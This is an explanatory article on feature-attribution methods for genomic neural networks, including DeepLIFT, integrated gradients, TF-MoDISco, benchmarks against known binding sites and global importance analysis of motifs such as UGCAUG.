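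The 2017 test with GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, which exposed the jumps in gradient × input, also compared other methods. The random letters had probabilities of 0.3 each for A and T and 0.2 each for C and G, and a sequence could contain up to three copies of each motif. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter had neither, and the rest had only one of the two. The network had separate outputs for "GATA1 present", "TAL1 present" and "both present". A good method should score TAL1 sites high for the TAL1 output and low for the GATA1 output, and give stronger matches higher scores. For the "both present" output, it should score each motif higher in sequences that also contained the other.

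Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave TAL1 sites positive scores for the GATA1 output. It also failed to show that the third output needs both motifs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule did better, but for the third output they sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less. RevealCancel avoided this error, but using it in every layer made the maps noisier. The best version used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. On handwritten digits, however, using RevealCancel in every layer worked best.

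The test shows how well methods find motifs, but none of its criteria compares a motif's total score with the drop in output from removing the motif. One result suggests the two would differ. When a sequence had several TAL1 sites, DeepLIFT spread the importance across them, so each site's score depended on how many others there were.

A final sigmoid makes this sharing worse. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, an input of 100 scores 0.5 alone, but when a second input is also 100, each scores only 0.25. As with gradients, the remedy is to score contributions to the sum before the sigmoid, which gives each input 100 in either case.

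### The choice of reference

Every score from these methods is a difference, so changing the reference changes the score. Suppose a model adds a weight for the letter at each position, and the weights at one position are 0.5 for A, 1.0 for C, 2.5 for G and 0 for U. If the sequence has a G there, its score depends on the reference as follows:

| Reference at this position | Score of the G |
|---|---|
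| All four entries zero | 2.5 |
| A quarter of each letter | 1.5 |
| 0.3 A, 0.2 C, 0.2 G, 0.3 U | 1.65 |
| A G | 0 |

The result in the last row holds for any model under integrated gradients, because an entry that has the same value in the input and the reference always scores zero. A black pixel compared with a black image therefore scores zero even if the prediction depends on it.

The all-zeros reference has another problem with DNA: it lies off the simplex. The earlier shift of the weights by 3, which changes no prediction for a real sequence, would raise the G's score in the first row to 5.5 and leave the other rows unchanged. Subtracting the mean from the first layer's weights, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in 2016, makes all zeros equivalent to a quarter of each letter. In 2017 they used the background letter frequencies as the reference, and also got sensible results by averaging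 over shuffled copies of each sequence.

Some references can make these methods miss the effects of saturated inputs again. If the reference for the saturated network is (1, 0), the output there is already 1, and both inputs score zero at (1, 1). A shuffled sequence that happens to contain a strong binding site could have the same effect, which is a good reason to average over many shuffled sequences. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference with an output near zero and no signal of its own. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues still list the reference among the technical choices that affect attribution results.

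### An impossibility theorem

No choice of reference makes such scores reliable for an arbitrary model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

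Suppose someone wants to know from the scores how the output behaves when one input varies slightly around its present value, for example whether it rises or falls. Let specificity be the chance of a correct verdict when one behaviour holds, and sensitivity the chance when the other does, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

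The theorem has two conditions. The input must vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the small range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

Two models with a single input illustrate why the theorem holds. The reference is 0 and the actual input is 1. Model A outputs the input itself. Model B rises from 0 to 1.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs change by 1 between the reference and the input, so a method that satisfies completeness must give the input a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in the input raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradient differs between the two, at +1 for A and −1 for B, and Bilodeau and colleagues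 prove that it always succeeds for small enough changes.

They also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at predicting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Simpler local methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

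It is less clear how much of this applies to DNA. Bilodeau and colleagues say their proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, and a DNA position has only four. But a smaller version of the result already holds for AND and OR, which have only two possible values per input. The two functions have identical Shapley values, so no rule that uses only Shapley values can determine whether removing one input will lower the output by 1 or by 0.

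The theorem is about the worst case. Training may produce better-behaved models, but one needs a reason to believe that it does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and querying the model repeatedly.

### When the sum over a motif is fair

Fully additive models are one exception to the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues show that in these models, each SHAP score is exactly that input's own effect relative to the baseline. Adding the scores over a motif then gives the motif's effect.

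The effects of the letters inside the motif need not be additive. Suppose the model is *g*(motif) + *h*(rest of the sequence), where *g* can be any function. SHAP and integrated gradients score the two parts separately and add the results. The motif's letters score zero for *h*, which does not depend on them, and by completeness their scores for *g* add up to the full change in *g* from the reference. This is an advantage over mutagenesis, as the earlier UGCAUG examples show. In the table below, the reference contains no matching letters.

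| Model and motif | Effect of removing the motif | Sum of its single-letter effects | Sum of its SHAP or integrated gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One motif with a threshold | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| One of two copies under a ceiling of 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two motifs that multiply | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| An intact motif whose partner has three wrong letters | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is correct because all the interactions are among the motif's own letters. In the second, a copy's score of 1 is halfway between its effect on its own (2) and its effect when the other copy is present (0). In the third, the two motifs split the output of 4 equally, although removing either one would lower the output by 4. The method still misses the motif without its partner, because the output is zero all the way from the reference to the sequence.

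How far one can trust the sum therefore depends on the interactions between the motif and the rest of the sequence. For Shapley values, the sum cannot differ from the effect of removing the motif by more than the total size of those interactions. When a network such as ResidualBind adds up the effects of separate binding sites, the sum should be a fair estimate, provided the reference contains no site. For a protein such as VTS1, whose motif works only in the loop of a hairpin, the letters that form the stem receive part of the credit, so the motif's sum can be well below the effect of removing it.

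## Do first-order maps still find motifs in practice?

First-order maps often show motifs, because locating a motif is easier than measuring its effect. In the earlier model with a threshold, the six single-letter scores of UGCAUG add up to three times the motif's effect, but on the map they still form a block of six tall letters on a flat background. A block like this appears when the prediction depends on the motif and nothing else in the sequence can substitute for it.

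A block is also easier to pick out from noise than a single letter. Suppose each motif letter scores 1, and every score on the map has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single motif letter is then hard to tell from a background letter. But the six motif scores add up to 6 on average, while the error in their sum has a standard deviation of only √6, or about 2.4.

### How TF-MoDISco turns maps into motifs

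If a network has learned a motif, the same high-scoring block should recur on many maps. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that cuts high-scoring segments out of many maps and clusters similar ones into motifs. The program accepts scores from most attribution methods.

TF-MoDISco slides a window along each map and adds up the scores inside it. It sets a threshold for unusually high sums by comparing them with sums from shuffled sequences. If the user doesn't supply shuffled sequences, it fits a noise distribution to the map's own scores, a method that assumes the small ones are mostly noise. It then takes the window with the largest sum, extends it on both sides to form a segment called a seqlet, discards the windows that overlap it by more than half, and repeats. By default,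 if fewer than 3% of the windows pass the threshold, it lowers the threshold until 3% do. It can therefore produce seqlets even from maps that contain only noise, and later steps have to filter these out.

Next the program compares the seqlets with one another at many alignments. Correlation works badly for this because one large score can dominate it. Take the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). Their correlation with (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), which matches them at one position, is 0.98. Their correlation with (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), which matches them at six positions, is only 0.87. TF-MoDISco instead uses a measure called continuous Jaccard similarity:

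*J*(*v*, *w*) = Σ *sᵢ* min(|*vᵢ*|, |*wᵢ*|) / Σ max(|*vᵢ*|, |*wᵢ*|)

where *sᵢ* is 1 if the two scores at position *i* have the same sign and −1 if they don't. On this measure the two comparisons come to 4/11 and 7/11, so the seqlet that matches at six positions is now the more similar one.

TF-MoDISco clusters similar seqlets, then aligns the members of each cluster, averages their scores and trims the edges. Nagai and colleagues call the result a contribution weight matrix. Because TF-MoDISco pools many maps, it can recover a motif that is buffered in some sequences if the motif stands out in enough others, but not one that is buffered in all of them.

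A recovered motif's shape does not measure its effect, although a contribution weight matrix looks much like a position weight matrix. Before comparing seqlets, the program divides each one's scores by the sum of their absolute values. Scores of (1, 2, 1) and (10, 20, 10) both become (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), so a weak site and a strong one can end up in the same cluster. The final average uses the original scores, but only from the segments that passed the threshold.

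Suppose the model's output can't exceed 2. Half of the sequences contain one copy of UGCAUG, and each of its letters scores 1. The other half contain two copies, and all of their letters score 0. The program finds seqlets only in the first half, so it draws six letters of height 1, which add up to 6. Removing one copy lowers the output by 2 in the first half and doesn't change it in the second, so the average effect across all the sequences is 1.

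### An audit against known binding sites

Published examples are weak evidence of how often maps succeed, because researchers choose which examples to show. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods in genomics between 2010 and 2025. A manual check of 100 papers found the extraction 98% accurate. Of all the studies, 86% used only one method, and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most showed between one and three successes, and fewer than 3% tested an interpretation in the laboratory.

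In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou and colleagues then ran their own systematic test. They fine-tuned three genomic foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on DNA, to predict whether each of five proteins binds a sequence. The models were DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). The researchers used about 289,000 training sequences and kept all of chromosome 9 for testing.

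Zhou and colleagues scored the sequences with five methods: mutagenesis, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME changes many random parts of the input and fits an additive model to the resulting predictions. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one position alters the letters that the model predicts at the others, and they averaged these effects into one score per position. Only mutagenesis is strictly first-order, and the audit did not include plain gradient saliency.

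They took the true positions from UniBind, a database of experimentally supported binding sites. On each map, they found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and calculated its overlap with the known site, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the results for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models.

| Protein | Reason for choosing it | Accuracy of NTv3 | Median overlap |
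|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long motif with a strong signal | 0.950 | Above 0.5 |
| MAX | Long motif with a strong signal | 0.885 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif of about 6 letters | 0.941 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in G and C | 0.872 | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in promoters rich in A and T | 0.853 | Near 0 |

All five methods did reasonably well for CTCF, and many of the CTCF maps matched the known site almost perfectly. The GATA1 figure does not apply to the categorical Jacobian, which had a median near zero. For SP1 and TBP, every method failed on the great majority of sequences, although Zhou and colleagues say it would still have been easy to find good-looking examples to publish.

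An overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 is poor but well above chance. A 10-letter window placed at random in a 200-letter sequence would touch a 10-letter site only about 10% of the time, so the median overlap would be 0. Random placement may be too easy a standard, though, because Zhou and colleagues centred each sequence on the peak of the binding signal. If the sites tend to lie near that peak, a method that always marked the middle of the sequence would also beat chance.

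### How much the methods disagreed

Zhou and colleagues also ranked the positions on each map by absolute score and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of methods. The average correlation ranged from −0.021, for integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian, to 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME. They concluded that a researcher who uses only one method risks relying on an arbitrary view of the model.

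Rank correlation is a poor test of whether two maps show the same motif, because most positions on a map are background. Two methods might both rank the ten letters of a motif above the other 190 letters of a sequence, but order the letters within each group at random. They would agree completely on where the motif is, yet their expected rank correlation would be only 0.14.

The second comparison used only the 20 highest-scoring positions on each map and measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. A typical pair of these maps therefore shared about 13 of their top 20 positions, since two sets of 20 that share 13 contain 27 different positions, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues describe this result as agreement on fewer than half of the most important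 positions, which understates the overlap.

Two methods can agree on a short motif and still have a low similarity. If each picks 20 positions in a 200-letter sequence, including all six letters of a GATA1 site and 14 others at random, they share about seven positions, and their similarity is 0.21.

Some of the disagreement is also expected because the methods measure different things. The categorical Jacobian, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, concerns the letters a model predicts, while the other four methods concern predicted binding. Mutagenesis and integrated gradients give different scores wherever letters interact, even when both are calculated correctly, so disagreement doesn't prove that either map is wrong. The poor overlap with known sites is stronger evidence of a problem, since it doesn't depend on comparing methods.

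### Deletion and insertion tests

A map can miss the known binding site and still describe the network correctly, if the network bases its prediction on something else. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran two tests that compare the scores only with the model's own predictions. In the deletion test, they replaced positions with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the predicted probability of binding. If the scores are good, the probability should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. In the insertion test, they started from a sequence of Ns and restored the letters in the same order. Good scores should then make the probability rise quickly, which gives a large area.

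For CTCF in NTv3, mutagenesis caused the fastest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients, while DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian caused the slowest. Most of the difference between methods appeared within the first 20 to 50 positions. No method was best every time across the five proteins. Integrated gradients usually had the best areas in both tests, but its results varied widely between sequences.

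Mutagenesis has an advantage in the deletion test because both alter letters and measure the change in output. If the model is additive, and masking a letter has the same effect as replacing it, then removing letters in order of their mutagenesis scores makes the output fall as fast as possible. So a good result for mutagenesis partly confirms that its scores measure what they are defined to measure.

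The test is more informative when letters interact, because it removes many positions together but orders them by their single-position scores. With the two copies of UGCAUG under a ceiling of 2, mutagenesis scores all twelve letters 0, the same as the background, so the deletion order is arbitrary and the output may stay at its maximum through many deletions. Integrated gradients, with a reference that contains no matching letters, gives each of the twelve letters the same positive score. The test therefore deletes these letters first, and the output reaches 0 after at most eight deletions. Such buffering could explain why integrated gradients did better than mutagenesis for most of the proteins, but the audit didn't test for it.

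Masking also scatters Ns through a sequence, making it unlike most of the network's training data, so the prediction may fall because of the Ns rather than the loss of a motif. One remedy is to retrain the network on the masked sequences, a procedure called Remove and Retrain, but doing this for every method and every level of masking takes a lot of computation. Masking random positions as well and reporting the difference takes less computation, and Zhou and colleagues recommend this check in their guidelines.

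The results for SP1 and TBP show why such a check matters. For both proteins, the area in the deletion test was close to 1.0 for all five methods, so the probability of binding stayed high until nearly every letter was gone. Zhou and colleagues infer that no method reliably found the features behind these predictions. But deleting letters in a bad order is unlikely to produce this result by itself. If a prediction depended on a single 10-letter site, random deletion would hit the site after about 9% of the sequence on average, and the probability would start to fall early. For the area to approach 1.0, all five methods would have to rank the site's letters almost last. More likely, the prediction did not depend on any one site, or the network responds to heavily masked sequences in a way that has little to do with binding.

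### The model's fault or the method's

The choice of negative examples could explain why a network would ignore the SP1 site. Zhou and colleagues took the negative examples from parts of the genome where the protein does not bind and matched them to the positive examples by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching base composition. If the regions that SP1 binds contain more G and C than the negative examples, a network can predict well just by counting those letters.

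Every G and C would then contribute a little to the prediction, and the map would show low scores spread over the whole sequence. The highest-scoring window would fall wherever G and C were densest, and its overlap with the SP1 site could easily be near zero. This map would accurately describe a network that had learned a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues also suspect base composition, but they describe it as confounding the explanations. If the network does use composition, the explanations are correct and the problem is in the training data.

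A network might also predict TBP binding from the sites of other proteins that bind the same promoters. The map would then highlight those sites, which would count as a failure under the overlap score. The score uses only the best window on each map, so a map that shows the TBP site clearly also gets 0 if another block ranks slightly higher.

A network can predict accurately by using a shortcut, so high accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. Low accuracy is more informative, because the network may not have learned the motif at all. DNABERT-2's accuracy for MAX was only 0.587, so a poor map from that model would be weak evidence about the method that made it. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless count this result as part of their evidence that the models had learned meaningful patterns.

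The maps located GATA1 sites much less well than CTCF sites. This is harder to explain by the model alone, because NTv3 was almost as accurate for GATA1 as for CTCF. The attribution methods may be the cause, or the sequences may contain several GATA1 sites that buffer one another or that UniBind does not list. Inserting the motif into random sequences could show whether the network responds to it. Retraining the network with negative examples that have the same base composition as the positive ones could show whether it relies on composition.

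### Sequences with planted motifs

Researchers usually make their own sequences when they want to know the right answer in advance. *inMOTIFin* (2025), which presents a program for simulating regulatory DNA, gives the usual reason, which is that the right answer for real sequences is mostly unknown. The GATA1 and TAL1 test of DeepLIFT was an early example. Such tests can be too easy because researchers often place the motifs at random and use simple rules, while real motifs tend to occur together and at preferred positions.

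Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, made the simulation harder by starting from real data. They took 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible in one of five human cell lines and used standard software to find the motifs in them. They then shuffled each sequence to destroy any motifs the software had missed, and put the detected motifs back in their original places. For the negative examples, they took motifs from stretches that are accessible only in other cell types and placed them into shuffled copies of the positive sequences. Both sets therefore had the same base composition, so a network could not succeed by counting Gs and Cs. Because the negative examples also contained motifs, the network had to learn something about the combinations and positions of motifs.

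They fine-tuned two networks for each cell line, one based on a successor of DeepSEA and one on Basset, and compared 19 versions of six types of attribution method. For every sequence, they ranked the positions by absolute score and measured how consistently the planted motifs ranked above the background. DeepLIFT generally did best and mutagenesis second best. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, although it was designed as an improvement.

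Prakash and colleagues think the likely reason is the straight line from the reference to the sequence, where the points in between contain fractions of letters. They found that the network's output did not change smoothly along this line, and at some points was further from its final value than at the start. The choice of reference also greatly affected DeepLIFT, which did consistently better with shuffled copies of the sequence than with an all-zeros reference or one based on average letter frequencies. The improvement levelled off at about 20 copies.

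They give two possible reasons why mutagenesis came second. Changing one letter may not be enough to disrupt some of the motifs, which would be a fault of the method. Alternatively, the network may not use some of the planted motifs because other features they need are missing, in which case their low scores are correct. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, since planting a motif guarantees that it is in the sequence but not that the network uses it. The better of the two networks had an AUC of only 0.795 to 0.845, so it may have missed some motifs. The evaluation also used the 10,000 sequences in each cell line with the strongest predictions, where saturation is most likely.

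The network for TAL and GATA described at the start is a clearer case against the methods. Its maps were noisy even though it was nearly perfectly accurate, and it could hardly have been that accurate without using the motifs in some way.

The ranking of methods can change with the difficulty of the simulation. A method based on GradCAM, which gives each convolutional filter one weight for the whole sequence, did well in an earlier benchmark. The network in that benchmark only had to find a TAL1 motif, which has a six-letter core, and a single filter could recognise it. The same method did poorly in the harder simulation, because a filter's importance there depends on its position and on which other filters respond nearby.

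The audit of foundation models produced yet another ranking. Integrated gradients did well in its deletion and insertion tests, and DeepLIFT caused one of the slowest falls for CTCF. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so neither result refutes the other, but a ranking from one network may not hold for another. This matters especially for simulations with small networks. *BaGGLS* (2025), for example, tests a way of finding interactions in attribution scores, and its simulation uses shallow convolutional networks to avoid overfitting the synthetic data.

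### Planted variants in human genotypes

In a larger test, Reynolds and Pan (2025, *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*) separated additive effects from interactions. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. These variants are scattered over the genome and are not letters of a motif, but the study addresses the same question of whether single-input scores reveal joint effects.

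The researchers added 400 artificial variants to the real ones. A hundred had additive effects, so each copy changed height by about the same amount. A hundred were dominant, so one copy had the full effect, and a hundred were recessive, so they had an effect only with two copies. The last hundred formed 50 epistatic pairs, in which neither variant alone was related to height but the combination was. They then counted how many artificial variants ranked in the top 1% of all variants by attribution score. A random ranking would place 1% of them there.

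| Method (without noise averaging) | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Epistatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% | 99% | 15% | 20% |
| Gradient SHAP | 100% | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| DeepLIFT | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 100% | 39% | 1% | 20% |
| Linear regression on each variant | 100% | 83% | 0% | 0% |

Every method found all the additive variants but only a fifth of the epistatic ones. Even in the top 10% of the ranking, the attribution methods found at most 35% of the epistatic variants. SmoothGrad made almost no difference to the results for these variants.

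Gradient saliency found some epistatic variants even though it varies one input at a time. Suppose two variants contribute (*g*₁ − *m*₁)(*g*₂ − *m*₂) to a person's predicted height, where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the numbers of copies the person carries and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the population averages. The slope with respect to *g*₁ is *g*₂ − *m*₂, which is positive for some people, negative for others, and zero on average. Reynolds and Pan averaged the absolute values of the scores over about 33,000 people, so the positive and negative slopes did not cancel. The scores can therefore show that each variant matters, but not that the two interact.

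The missing 80% may again be due to the network. All four attribution methods found the same share of epistatic variants, although they differed greatly on the dominant ones. This suggests that the network had learned only some of the pairs, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it doesn't separately measure what the network learned.

Gradient saliency probably does better on dominant and recessive variants because it doesn't use a reference. The other three methods compared each person with the most common genotype, so a variant scores zero for everyone who has that genotype, which for the artificial variants was usually most people. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, which moves those people slightly away from the reference. With it, the other three methods found 99% of the dominant variants and 24% of the recessive ones.

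## How can the effect of a whole pattern be measured?

The tests with planted motifs could not show whether a network had failed to use a motif or a map had failed to show it. Researchers can find out by changing all the letters of the motif together and comparing the network's predictions before and after. They can either replace the motif in a real sequence or insert it into sequences that lack it.

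### Removing a motif from a real sequence

To remove a motif from a sequence *x*, one overwrites it with random letters, runs the network on the result, and repeats this with *M* different replacements:

removal effect = *f*(*x*) − (1/*M*) Σ *f*(*x* with replacement *m*)

Averaging over many replacements keeps an accidental site in one of them from distorting the result much. If the network responds to any six-letter word that matches UGCAUG in at least five places, about one random replacement in 216 is a site, and sites can also form where the new letters meet the old ones. With 100 replacements, one accidental site shifts the average by only 1% of the site's effect.

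Other ways of removing letters have different side effects. Cutting the motif out moves everything after it six places forward, which changes the spacing between motifs on either side of it. Replacing it with blanks cannot create a new motif, but Koo and colleagues object that blanks are unrealistic because no real sequence contains them.

Some researchers use blanks anyway. In *TSPTFBS 2.0*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to predict from 500-letter DNA sequences where 389 plant proteins bind. They slid a ten-letter window of blanks (Ns) along a sequence, one letter at a time, and recorded the predicted probability of binding at each step. This takes about 490 predictions per sequence, a third of what mutagenesis needs, and doesn't require knowing beforehand where the motif is. They wanted to find stretches that plant breeders could target with genome editing, so the removal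 effect in the particular sequence is the right quantity, whatever the motif does elsewhere.

### Why removal and insertion can disagree

Removal tests whether the motif is necessary in one sequence, and insertion tests whether it is sufficient in others. The results can differ, as they do for the RNA with two copies of UGCAUG, where each copy is worth 2 but the output cannot exceed 2. Replacing either copy alone leaves the output at 2, so neither copy is necessary. But inserting a single copy into random RNAs raises the output from about 0 to about 2, so one copy is sufficient. Both results are correct, but a researcher who ran only the removal test might wrongly conclude that the network does not respond to the motif.

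When the effects of two motifs multiply, removal instead measures a larger effect than insertion. Removing either motif from a sequence that contains both lowers the output by 4, while inserting one into random sequences changes the output very little because the other motif is missing.

Both experiments subtract a prediction without the motif from a prediction with it, but they use different surrounding sequences. If the model has the form *g*(motif) + *h*(rest of the sequence), the contribution of the surroundings cancels and the two results agree, provided the motif is at the same position and similar letters replace it in both. A clear gap between the results is therefore evidence that the motif interacts with something else in the real sequence, but it doesn't identify what.

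### Global importance analysis

Koo and colleagues turned the insertion experiment into a general procedure, which they call global importance analysis. One first chooses a pattern and a position for it, then draws *N* background sequences. The network predicts each background twice, once as it is and once with the pattern written over the letters at the chosen position. The global importance of the pattern is the average difference:

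global importance ≈ (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*xₙ* with pattern) − *f*(*xₙ*)]

The sum runs over the *N* backgrounds. The term in square brackets is the local effect, the change in one background. For ResidualBind, Koo and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic RNAs of 41 letters, so one measurement took 2,000 predictions. They plotted both the average and the spread of the 1,000 local effects. The spread can reveal a pattern that raises the output in some backgrounds and lowers it in others, even if these effects cancel in the average.

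Using every background twice, with and without the pattern, makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the predictions for the backgrounds have a standard deviation of 1 and the pattern adds 0.1 to each prediction. Comparing 1,000 backgrounds that contain the pattern with 1,000 different ones that lack it would give a difference with a standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045, so an effect of 0.1 would barely stand out. Subtracting the two predictions for each background gives exactly 0.1 every time.

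In principle, one could calculate global importance from laboratory measurements alone. If six-letter words were spread evenly among the roughly 241,000 RNAs of RNAcompete, about 59 would have UGCAUG at any given position, enough for a rough average. But the chance that even one RNA had copies at two given positions would be only about 1.4%. The network can make a prediction for any RNA, including the many that nobody has made.

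Koo and Ploenzke identify global importance with the average causal effect (ACE):

ACE = E[*y*(*x* with do(*xᵢ* = *α*))] − E[*y*(*x*)]

Here E is the mean over a population of sequences, and *α* is now a whole pattern starting at position *i*. The reasoning is the same as in a randomised drug trial, where random assignment ensures that patients who receive the drug do not differ systematically from those who don't. In the computer version, each background appears both with and without the pattern, so only the pattern can explain the difference.

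The effect is a change in the network's prediction, as with mutagenesis. Koo and Ploenzke stress that the method does not establish causes in the cell, which only a laboratory experiment can do.

### The choice of backgrounds

The background sequences should resemble the network's training data, because the network's predictions for very unfamiliar sequences may be wrong. They should also not contain other patterns that regularly interfere with the one being tested. These aims conflict because the most realistic backgrounds are the training sequences themselves, which contain all their original motifs, so researchers have used several compromises.

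| Background | What it preserves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters drawn separately for each position from the average frequencies there (a profile) | Biases tied to particular positions | It has no dependencies between letters, so it loses folding and motif pairs |
| Shuffled real sequences | The number of each letter | It loses position biases as well |
| Shuffled real sequences with the same adjacent pairs (a dinucleotide shuffle) | The number of each two-letter combination | It loses longer patterns |
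| Real sequences | Everything | Their own motifs can mask or strengthen the pattern |
| Sequences designed for one question, such as hairpins | The feature under test | The result may hold only for that design |

Koo and colleagues tried seven backgrounds with ResidualBind: a profile, the two kinds of shuffle, and real RNAs from each quarter of the range of measured binding scores. The choice of background hardly changed their main results. They caution that this may be specific to RNAcompete, whose designers chose diverse RNAs, so that almost any random sequence resembles the data. For other data, they advise repeating the analysis with several backgrounds.

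The choice probably matters more for mammalian DNA. Nagai and colleagues report that random sequences can drive gene activity in yeast but are largely inactive in mammalian systems. A motif that works only with partners may therefore appear to have no effect in a random background, like the multiplied motif above. Nagai and colleagues also warn that a network that generalises poorly to altered sequences can give misleading results even when the interpretation method is sound.

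Another option is to insert the motif into real sequences that the protein does not bind. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 of the negative examples for each protein and inserted its motif at five positions, 100 letters apart. For each sequence, they averaged the predictions over the positions and subtracted the prediction for the unmodified sequence. They then averaged the differences over all the sequences. Averaging over positions avoids relying on one arbitrary position, but it would hide a preference for the middle of the sequence.

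A random background may already contain the motif being inserted. A random 41-letter RNA has 36 places where a six-letter word can start, so about 0.9% of such RNAs already contain UGCAUG. In a random DNA sequence of 2,114 letters, the input length of some newer networks, a given six-letter word occurs on average about 0.5 times per strand. For a short motif in a long background, the average insertion effect is therefore partly the effect of adding another copy, which is smaller than the effect of the first copy if the output saturates.

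### What ResidualBind had learned about RBFOX1

The mutagenesis maps for RBFOX1 had suggested that several weak sites can together make up for the lack of an intact UGCAUG. The maps did not show how the sites' contributions combine, because mutagenesis never changes a whole site.

Koo and colleagues therefore inserted one, two and then three copies of UGCAUG into the synthetic RNAs, starting at positions 4, 11 and 18. They did the same with AGAAUG, a weak site that differs from UGCAUG by two letters. For both sequences, the average prediction rose roughly linearly with the number of copies, so the sites contributed additively. They also varied the gap between two copies of UGCAUG and found that the combined effect shrank when the copies were too close. They attribute this to steric hindrance, meaning that two protein molecules get in each other's way. The network's behaviour is consistent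 with that explanation, though the network contains no representation of the molecules' size.

"Additive" here refers to the scale on which the researchers trained this version of ResidualBind, log(*S* − *S*min + 1), where *S* is the measured binding score and *S*min is the lowest score in the experiment. Equal steps on that scale mean that each additional site multiplies *S* − *S*min + 1 by the same factor. The researchers tested no more than three copies, so they could not have seen the effect level off beyond that.

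### Searching for a pattern nobody has proposed

The clearest limitation of global importance analysis is that someone must first propose a pattern to insert. The motif for RBFOX1 was already known, but many proteins have no known motif. Their attribution maps are harder to interpret because there is no motif to compare the tall letters with.

When patterns are short, one can test them all. Koo and colleagues inserted each of the 4,096 six-letter words near the middle of the synthetic RNAs, and UGCAUG had the highest global importance. This was a strong result because the search used no prior knowledge of the motif beyond a suitable length. They then aligned the ten best words and averaged them, giving more weight to the more important ones. Across the RNAcompete experiments, the resulting logos resembled the motifs that the original researchers had derived from the same data with other methods.

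An exhaustive search needs four times as many predictions for each extra letter. With 1,000 backgrounds, testing all six-letter words takes about 4 million predictions, and testing all ten-letter words takes more than a billion. Pairs of motifs at every possible spacing are also impractical to test without a short list of motifs. Candidates for longer patterns have to come from another source, such as a database of known motifs or the clusters that TF-MoDISco finds in attribution maps. Koo and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution methods for a first look at the data and global importance analysis to test the resulting hypotheses.

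This division of labour misses a motif if buffering hides it on all the maps and it is in no database, because nobody will think of inserting it. An exhaustive search or a sliding window can sometimes help, but a window that covers only one of two buffered copies at a time will also miss the motif.

### Hairpins and a bias at one end

The maps for VTS1 had shown its motif in both high- and low-scoring RNAs, with attribution scores on either side that looked like noise. A folding program placed the motif in a hairpin loop only in the high-scoring RNAs, so the network may have learned about folding, and the apparent noise may have reflected the stem. But the RNAs also differed in many other ways.

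To isolate the effect of folding, Koo and colleagues designed background sequences in which positions 6 to 16 pair with positions 23 to 33, leaving a loop of six letters between them. They inserted GCUGGC, the best six-letter word for VTS1, into either the loop or the stem. As a control, they inserted it at the same positions in random RNAs, in case the network gave higher scores to words near the middle of any sequence. The predicted score was higher when the word was in the hairpin loop than in the other settings.

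The network had learned this from sequence alone. On the VTS1 data, its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.698, and adding the predicted folding as an input raised the correlation only to 0.707. The experiment also shows why averaging over random backgrounds can understate a motif's effect. Few random RNAs form a suitable hairpin around the inserted motif, so the average would dilute the effect the motif has in a loop.

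Koo and colleagues also noticed that, for many different proteins, the maps of the highest-scoring RNAs often had tall Gs and Cs towards the 3′ end, where copying of the chain finishes. The maps didn't show whether this was a common feature of binding sites, a sign of folding, or an artefact, and the folding program found no consistent structure there.

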